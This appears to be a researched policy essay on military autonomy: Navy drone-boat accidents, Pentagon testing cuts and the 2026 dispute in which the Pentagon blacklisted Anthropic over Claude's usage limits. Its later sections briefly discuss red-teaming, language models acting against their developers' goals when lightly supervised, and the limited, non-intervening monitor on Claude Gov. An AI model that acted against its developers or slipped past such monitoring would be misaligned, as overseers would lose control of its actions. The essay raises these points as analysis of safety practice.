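The Navy wants fleets of small boats that can move in swarms without a human commanding each one. Two of its suppliers are BlackSea Technologies, which makes the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, and Saronic, a venture-backed start-up. In July 2025 the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, tested boats from both companies. Reuters reported in August that one boat stalled and, while officials were trying to fix a software fault, the other hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the impact.

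In a more dangerous accident a few weeks earlier, a BlackSea craft suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat that was towing it, throwing the boat's captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

The Navy did not announce the collision or its cause. DefenseScoop first reported the capsizing, and the collision became public because someone gave Reuters videos of it. Reuters verified the videos with two sources and by matching the coastline and a hull number. A person with direct knowledge blamed both incidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software.

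The usual defence of risky trials is that engineers learn more from a crash in testing than from a flawless demonstration, and that a crash in testing does less harm than one in combat. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea all declined to comment. A Pentagon spokesperson came closest to making this argument, describing the trials as part of a "competitive and iterative approach, between operators and industry". Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, said the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the boats could and couldn't do.

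The defence is good if engineers find and fix the cause of each failure before the next trial. They may not have done so here. If Reuters' source is right that similar problems caused both incidents, engineers had either not understood the capsizing or not acted on it by the time the boats collided. But the source was anonymous, and "breakdowns in communication" could describe two quite different faults.

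After the collision, according to two people familiar with the matter, DIU indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. A series of setbacks also led officials to review the Navy unit that buys the boats. The Navy had already dismissed the unit's admiral after an inspector general upheld a complaint, and Reuters does not connect that dismissal with the trials. Neither firm has publicly described a change to its boats or test procedures. Pausing a contract pushes a supplier to improve, but it may also lead suppliers to keep quiet about faults.

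Unlike the MIT and Cornell engineers who jointly explained their 2007 collision, BlackSea and Saronic are competing for Navy orders, so each has a commercial reason to stay silent in addition to any military one. Engineers at other boat companies have learned about the July collision mainly from a leaked video, which doesn't show them how to prevent a similar one.

BlackSea was already building dozens of boats a month, and the Navy had committed at least $160 million to the company. At 30 boats a month, a fault that took four months to diagnose would be built into another 120. If the boats carried no weapons, as the name of BlackSea's craft suggests, Directive 3000.09 did not apply to them. There is no evidence that the cuts at DOT&E contributed to either accident. Both companies sell to the military, so their trials are weak evidence of how defence work affects a civilian firm's safety culture.

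### Slow adoption and hasty cuts

In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, former Army aviation officer Jake Steckler (2026) argues that the armed forces are still slow to adopt autonomy. He uses drones as a case study and draws on interviews with military officials, defence companies and academics. He finds that entrenched habits, slow procedures and a weakened industrial base all slow adoption, and that AI is far from transforming how the military fights. As an example of how slowly the military changes, he describes how the Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test.

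Some of the delay comes from technology that is not ready, which a shorter review would not fix. The best object-detection models that can run on a drone perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, because a small drone can't carry the necessary computer and battery. Steckler also points out that Waymo's cars, which carry far more equipment and drive on validated roads, still need remote workers to guide them through difficult situations.

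Steckler counts testing requirements among eight kinds of barrier, but he wants the Pentagon to modernise them rather than remove them. He thinks "gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity" could endanger soldiers and discourage adoption, because troops will not use machines they don't trust. The dogfighting trials support this point, since the pilots switched off a program that had won in simulation. Steckler also wants officials to accept more industrial and operational risk, invest in small firms and discard failures quickly.

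The charge that the Pentagon is acting hastily is therefore compatible with the finding that it is slow, because it can take years to change how it trains and organises troops and still remove most of a test office's staff within weeks. Speeding up those changes does not require weakening the test office. GAO found in a December 2025 report, cited in the letter from Congress, that the Pentagon's test policies did not consistently reflect leading practices such as involving testers early. By August 2026, according to the letter, the Pentagon had addressed none of GAO's 13 recommendations. Wallin wants better testing but also worries about officials "getting bogged down in process" by applying the same procedure to a personnel database and a weapon.

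### New managers and a new command

In summer 2026 Hegseth put most uncrewed systems under a single manager. The manager oversees all ground vehicles, all small aircraft and almost all sea vehicles, and reports to Deputy Secretary Stephen Feinberg, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The founding memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, says the United States has been slow to field such systems in large numbers. On 5 August the Navy created a similar post. The U.S. Navy's *Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager* (2026) attributes dispersed accountability and delayed deliveries to years of fragmented requirements and buying.

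On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin work by 1 October 2027. He wants it to "fuse procurement with operations" and link troops with entrepreneurs in fast cycles of adaptation, according to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will also set up its own component.

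These changes could improve testing. A single manager could require every supplier to pass the same trials and could report a fault found in a Navy boat to the Army team using the same software. Troops who work beside engineers can also reject a bad design early. In the drone-boat accidents, one company's software had to work with another's boat, and making one official responsible for such combinations would help.

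The danger is that testing loses its independence. A command that helps to choose a weapon, hurries it into service and then fights with it will find it awkward to report that the weapon does not work. DOT&E exists to make that judgment from outside, but it now has far fewer staff. Another difficulty is that Feinberg, as deputy secretary, can waive the senior reviews of autonomous weapons under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, and the manager responsible for delivering most uncrewed systems now reports to him.

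Early plans for the command emphasize speed. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November with deadlines for guidance to the services, new robotics careers, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander. None of the milestones the article reports concerns testing. The command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed systems while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does.

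Congress could still write independent testing into the law that creates the command. GAO has already asked whether DOT&E needs an explicit legal duty to oversee middle-tier programmes, which would close the gap that most worries DOT&E's staff. But according to the November memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation. The Pentagon could then set up much of the new organisation without a law in which Congress could require independent testing.

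## Frontier AI companies and military customers

The Pentagon's test offices examine weapons that the military wants to buy. Makers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, also set limits through usage policies, which state what customers may do with the models. In 2026 a dispute over two of these rules led the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic, one of its main AI suppliers. The lawsuits that followed revealed how the military tests a commercial model and how little the maker can see once the model is in use.

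### Project Maven and the rules that followed

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video with image-recognition software. Google's involvement became public in March 2018. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter objecting to Google being in "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. Google called its software "non-offensive". Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and left the company in 2025, describes such wording in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* as either a way to dampen criticism or a misunderstanding of how people and machines share work in war.

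After employees protested, Google decided not to renew its Project Maven contract and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir, so the protest changed Google's conduct more than the military's. Google and its competitors later relaxed their rules on military use.

| Date | Company | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google | No weapons or other technology whose main purpose is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people"; other military work allowed |
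| January 2024 | OpenAI | Drops its ban on "military and warfare" uses but still forbids using its services to develop or use weapons |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Lets selected agencies analyse foreign intelligence but keeps its bans on weapons design and malicious cyber operations |
| November 2024 | Meta | Opens its Llama models to US national security agencies and their contractors, as an exception to a general ban on military use |
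| February 2025 | Google | Removes the 2018 list and promises oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

The companies gave different reasons. Google's executives wrote that democracies should win a global competition for AI leadership. OpenAI wanted to allow national security work such as cybersecurity. Meta acted days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted Llama. Meta's rules had not stopped them because anyone can download Llama. None of these explanations is evidence that a military customer asked for the change, though each company was gaining access to a large market.

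Shoker argues that the policies are vague and change often because this preserves leaders' options. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI said that a Pentagon drone-swarm trial using its open models would have to comply with its usage policy. The trial reportedly used a model to turn spoken orders into digital commands. A reader of the policy could conclude either that this use helps to build a weapon or that the model is separate from the weapon.

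### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's military terms comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024 and Claude Gov, a version for national security work, in March 2025. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

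In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. By January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, which went well beyond what it had announced in 2024.

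On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, extended the demand to every contract for AI services, ordering officials in a memorandum on AI strategy to include "any lawful use" language. In one heading, he called for "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two restrictions on different grounds. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. This is an engineering claim that tests could confirm or refute. His argument about surveillance was mainly legal. AI can combine scattered data about Americans in ways that legislators had not foreseen, so a legal search could still reveal far more than the user intended, and better software would not remove that problem.

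### From ultimatum to blacklist

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to an account the government did not dispute. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

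Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

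The law Hegseth cited in his letter to Anthropic defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about the global supply of information technology. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, justified applying it to Anthropic in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Two days later, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a draft contract.

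### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), it challenged one designation in California and the other, made under a separate procurement law, in the federal appeals court in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a hearing. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also thought the government's conduct didn't fit a real fear of sabotage, because Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential and agencies were working with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

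The Washington court took the opposite view. In April it refused to suspend the designation during "an active military conflict", and on 25 September it ruled for the government by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

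Unpredictability is a serious reason to keep a model out of a weapon, but every large language model is unpredictable, including those the Pentagon bought instead. Unpredictability therefore can't explain why Anthropic alone was a risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and there appears to have been no decision by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in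 three major cases since 2018.

For now, the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems. Two weeks before the ruling, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the migration away from Claude was already nearly complete.

### Who decides which uses are acceptable

The government's best argument is that companies have no democratic mandate to impose their own rules on the military. Voters elect the president and Congress, and Congress writes the laws that bind the armed forces. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Department of War, "not a tech company" (CGTN (2026)).

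Michael also objected that the Pentagon would have to telephone Anthropic's leaders in real time for an exception to one of the two bans, which he recalled them saying at a meeting in December 2025. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But even if the supplier means well, granting exceptions by telephone is a poor arrangement, because no commander could sensibly depend on such a call during an attack.

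These arguments justify buying from another supplier, but they are a much weaker justification for stopping contractors from using Claude for unrelated work, especially as Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. They also do not settle whether a model is reliable enough for a particular use, even a legal one. The limits of the law are not always clear either. Shoker points to past administrations that interpreted the law to permit conduct independent lawyers considered plainly illegal.

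Anthropic's position also has a weakness, which is that the company would apparently decide for itself when Claude was reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei did not rule out such weapons for good, and the court's account of the negotiations gives no error rate that Claude would have to meet. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare altogether, whereas Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. Shoker is therefore too generous to the company in writing that it was asking only for existing American policy.

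OpenAI tried to satisfy both sides by accepting the "all lawful purposes" wording while announcing that nobody could use its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". Shoker thinks "direct" needs clarification, because a model could summarise sensor data or pass on orders within such a system without directing it. She expects OpenAI to look for uses of that kind. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the deal's reported technical safeguards "safety theater", though he was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer. The public descriptions of the deal do not make clear which rule would prevail if a use were lawful but broke OpenAI's stated limit.

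### How safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, object to how AI companies decide that a model is safe. They start from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, and who helped found the formal study of risk by asking "How safe is safe enough?" In his answer, engineers estimate how often a technology will kill people, and society decides through its institutions how many deaths it will accept in return for the benefits. Starr considered it a mark of autocracy when technical experts made the second decision.

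For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, about the level of risk that people routinely accept in daily life. His design target was 10⁻⁸, roughly a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards. In a country of 300 million people, the upper limit would allow 30,000 deaths a year and the target three. (Khlaaf and Myers West's quotation gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people, but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01.)

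The large gap between the two numbers shows why someone has to choose. In a 1969 article in *Science*, Starr tried to infer the public's choice from its behaviour. He estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues replied in 1978 that people can live with a risk without approving of it. The people they surveyed thought many existing risks were too high.

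Once society has set a threshold, engineers have to show that a product meets it. Khlaaf and Myers West give the example of safety integrity levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail when needed. The last column of the table shows how many trials in a row must succeed to give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the top of the band. If the top of the band is *p*, this is the smallest *n* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at most 0.05.

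| Level | Permitted failure rate | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The calculation works only if the trials resemble actual use, but a chatbot that might both summarise letters and help to choose targets has no single use to test. Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements rather than a generic vehicle.

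### Established safety engineering and AI companies' tests

Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of using the terms of safety engineering but changing what they mean. A safety case should argue that a system meets a threshold someone else has set. Google DeepMind's framework, they write, uses safety cases to help set the threshold, which lets a developer choose the standard its own system must meet. Other companies make claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number that a tester could check.

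They make a similar complaint about methods. Engineers traditionally look for hazards systematically, for example by listing every way each component could fail and tracing the consequences. AI companies rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers, and on general tests of ability. A high score on puzzles is weak evidence that a model can translate an intercepted call in Arabic accurately enough for someone to act on it. Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to work out how to evaluate such models, nevertheless chose to measure capabilities. A unit for "rapid" experimentation then replaced it.

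AI safety researchers have a good argument for red-teaming. A failure rate describes a pump well because usually no one is trying to make the pump fail, but an enemy will search for an input that makes a model fail and can then use it repeatedly. Ordinary trials could miss that input, so testers have to look for it deliberately. Red-teaming therefore belongs alongside hazard analysis, although finding no failures this way does not yield a failure rate.

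The charge that researchers ignored established methods is too broad. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024), one of the works criticised, recommends that developers define unacceptable outcomes and then assess each part of a system and how the parts interact. It still leaves the acceptable level of risk largely open, which is Khlaaf and Myers West's main point. They also dismiss worries about a model's own aims as speculative. But neither side in the Anthropic case disputed that large language models can act against their developers' goals, or that the danger grows when the models work with little supervision. A hazard analysis should include that possibility.

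Khlaaf and Myers West wrote in 2025 that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data. That claim has not held up well, because models have since found previously unknown weaknesses in cryptography, as Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. These discoveries do little to answer doubts about reliability in combat, though, because experts can check such a finding before relying on it, while a soldier may have no time to check a model's opinion that a truck is carrying missiles.

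According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operations. Defence officials could therefore argue that the Pentagon does not simply trust the companies. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and with baseline results. This is closer to intended use than a puzzle benchmark. Khlaaf and Myers West would object to the comparison with people, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The results are not public, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the evaluations are.

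Khlaaf and Myers West also idealise the older military rules, which fall well short of the broad democratic deliberation they want. MIL-STD-882E sets no fixed limit on deaths and lets officials accept risks on the public's behalf. Still, some defence officials share Khlaaf and Myers West's caution. The two cite Jane Rathbun, the Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models had inherent security vulnerabilities and did not recommend them for operational use.

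Under Starr's division of labour, Anthropic's Amodei was doing the engineer's job of reporting a risk when he told the Pentagon that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare. By prohibiting that use, he also made the decision that Starr reserved for society. Hegseth was right that this decision should not belong to a company. But when Hegseth demanded access for every lawful purpose, Congress had not debated how many mistakes an autonomous weapon may make, so society had not made the decision either.

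### Inside the companies

Google's staff had less influence after 2018. In April 2024 the company dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government. That August, *Time* reported that nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind had signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Google removed its list of banned applications six months later. Employees continued to protest, however. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor.

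Protesters may not be typical. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2020 that most AI professionals it surveyed at American companies were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. Respondents were more willing to do such work if it had a humanitarian use.

In a separate survey published in 2021, Baobao Zhang and colleagues polled authors at machine-learning conferences, many of them academics. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected much less to work on military logistics.

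The two surveys suggest that attitudes depend more on the task than on the customer. Both predate ChatGPT and the 2026 dispute, and neither followed the same people over time, so they can't show whether defence contracts changed anyone's mind or whether objectors left and more willing colleagues replaced them.

### What a supplier can see on a classified network

The clearest change in safety practice is in the product's safeguards. In the commercial version of Claude, they detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor that gives prompts a risk score. The monitor can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

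Anthropic also can't read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or switch off a model after delivery, so it could only rely on the Pentagon's promise to follow its usage policy. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to compile files on thousands of Americans, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak or from the Pentagon itself.

These limits protect military secrets and make sabotage by the supplier much harder, which undermined the government's case. They also cut off a source of safety information. If Claude Gov regularly mistranslated a word for "convoy", military users might notice, but Anthropic could correct the next model only if they reported the fault. The court's order describes the company responding to the Pentagon's feedback and requests, so Anthropic does receive some reports, but how many faults go unreported is unknown.

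The dispute may also discourage suppliers from speaking openly. Michael counted Anthropic's statements to the press as part of the risk. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, although the record does not show whether the concern was about reliability, law or morality. In a good safety culture, a supplier can ask such a question without penalty. Lin found that the government's actions had chilled speech. After the Washington ruling, the trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, warned that contractors would face more uncertainty (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)).

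### Military demand and commercial competition

Companies also relax their safety rules for reasons unrelated to the armed forces. In the same week that it refused Hegseth's terms, Anthropic revised its policy on delaying potentially catastrophic models so that it would no longer have to wait once it believed it had lost a significant lead over competitors. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* attributes such changes to the race between companies and between countries. Military demand is a poor explanation for Anthropic's change, since the company was resisting its military customer at the time.

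The weaker safeguards in Claude Gov most likely come from what national security customers need, including secrecy and permission to do things that a public chatbot should refuse. Competition is a poor explanation, because Anthropic sold Claude Gov and the commercial version in the same period and under the same commercial pressure, but only the commercial version could intervene. There is no sign that serving national security customers weakened the civilian product.

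The Pentagon's demands and pressure from competitors are hard to separate in OpenAI's agreement. The Pentagon demanded the "lawful" wording, and it could insist because other companies were ready to sell. Hegseth made this point to Anthropic when he mentioned his "many other vendors". But refusing can also help a company compete. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after Anthropic turned the Pentagon down, so the refusal is not clear evidence of a safety culture that accepts losses.
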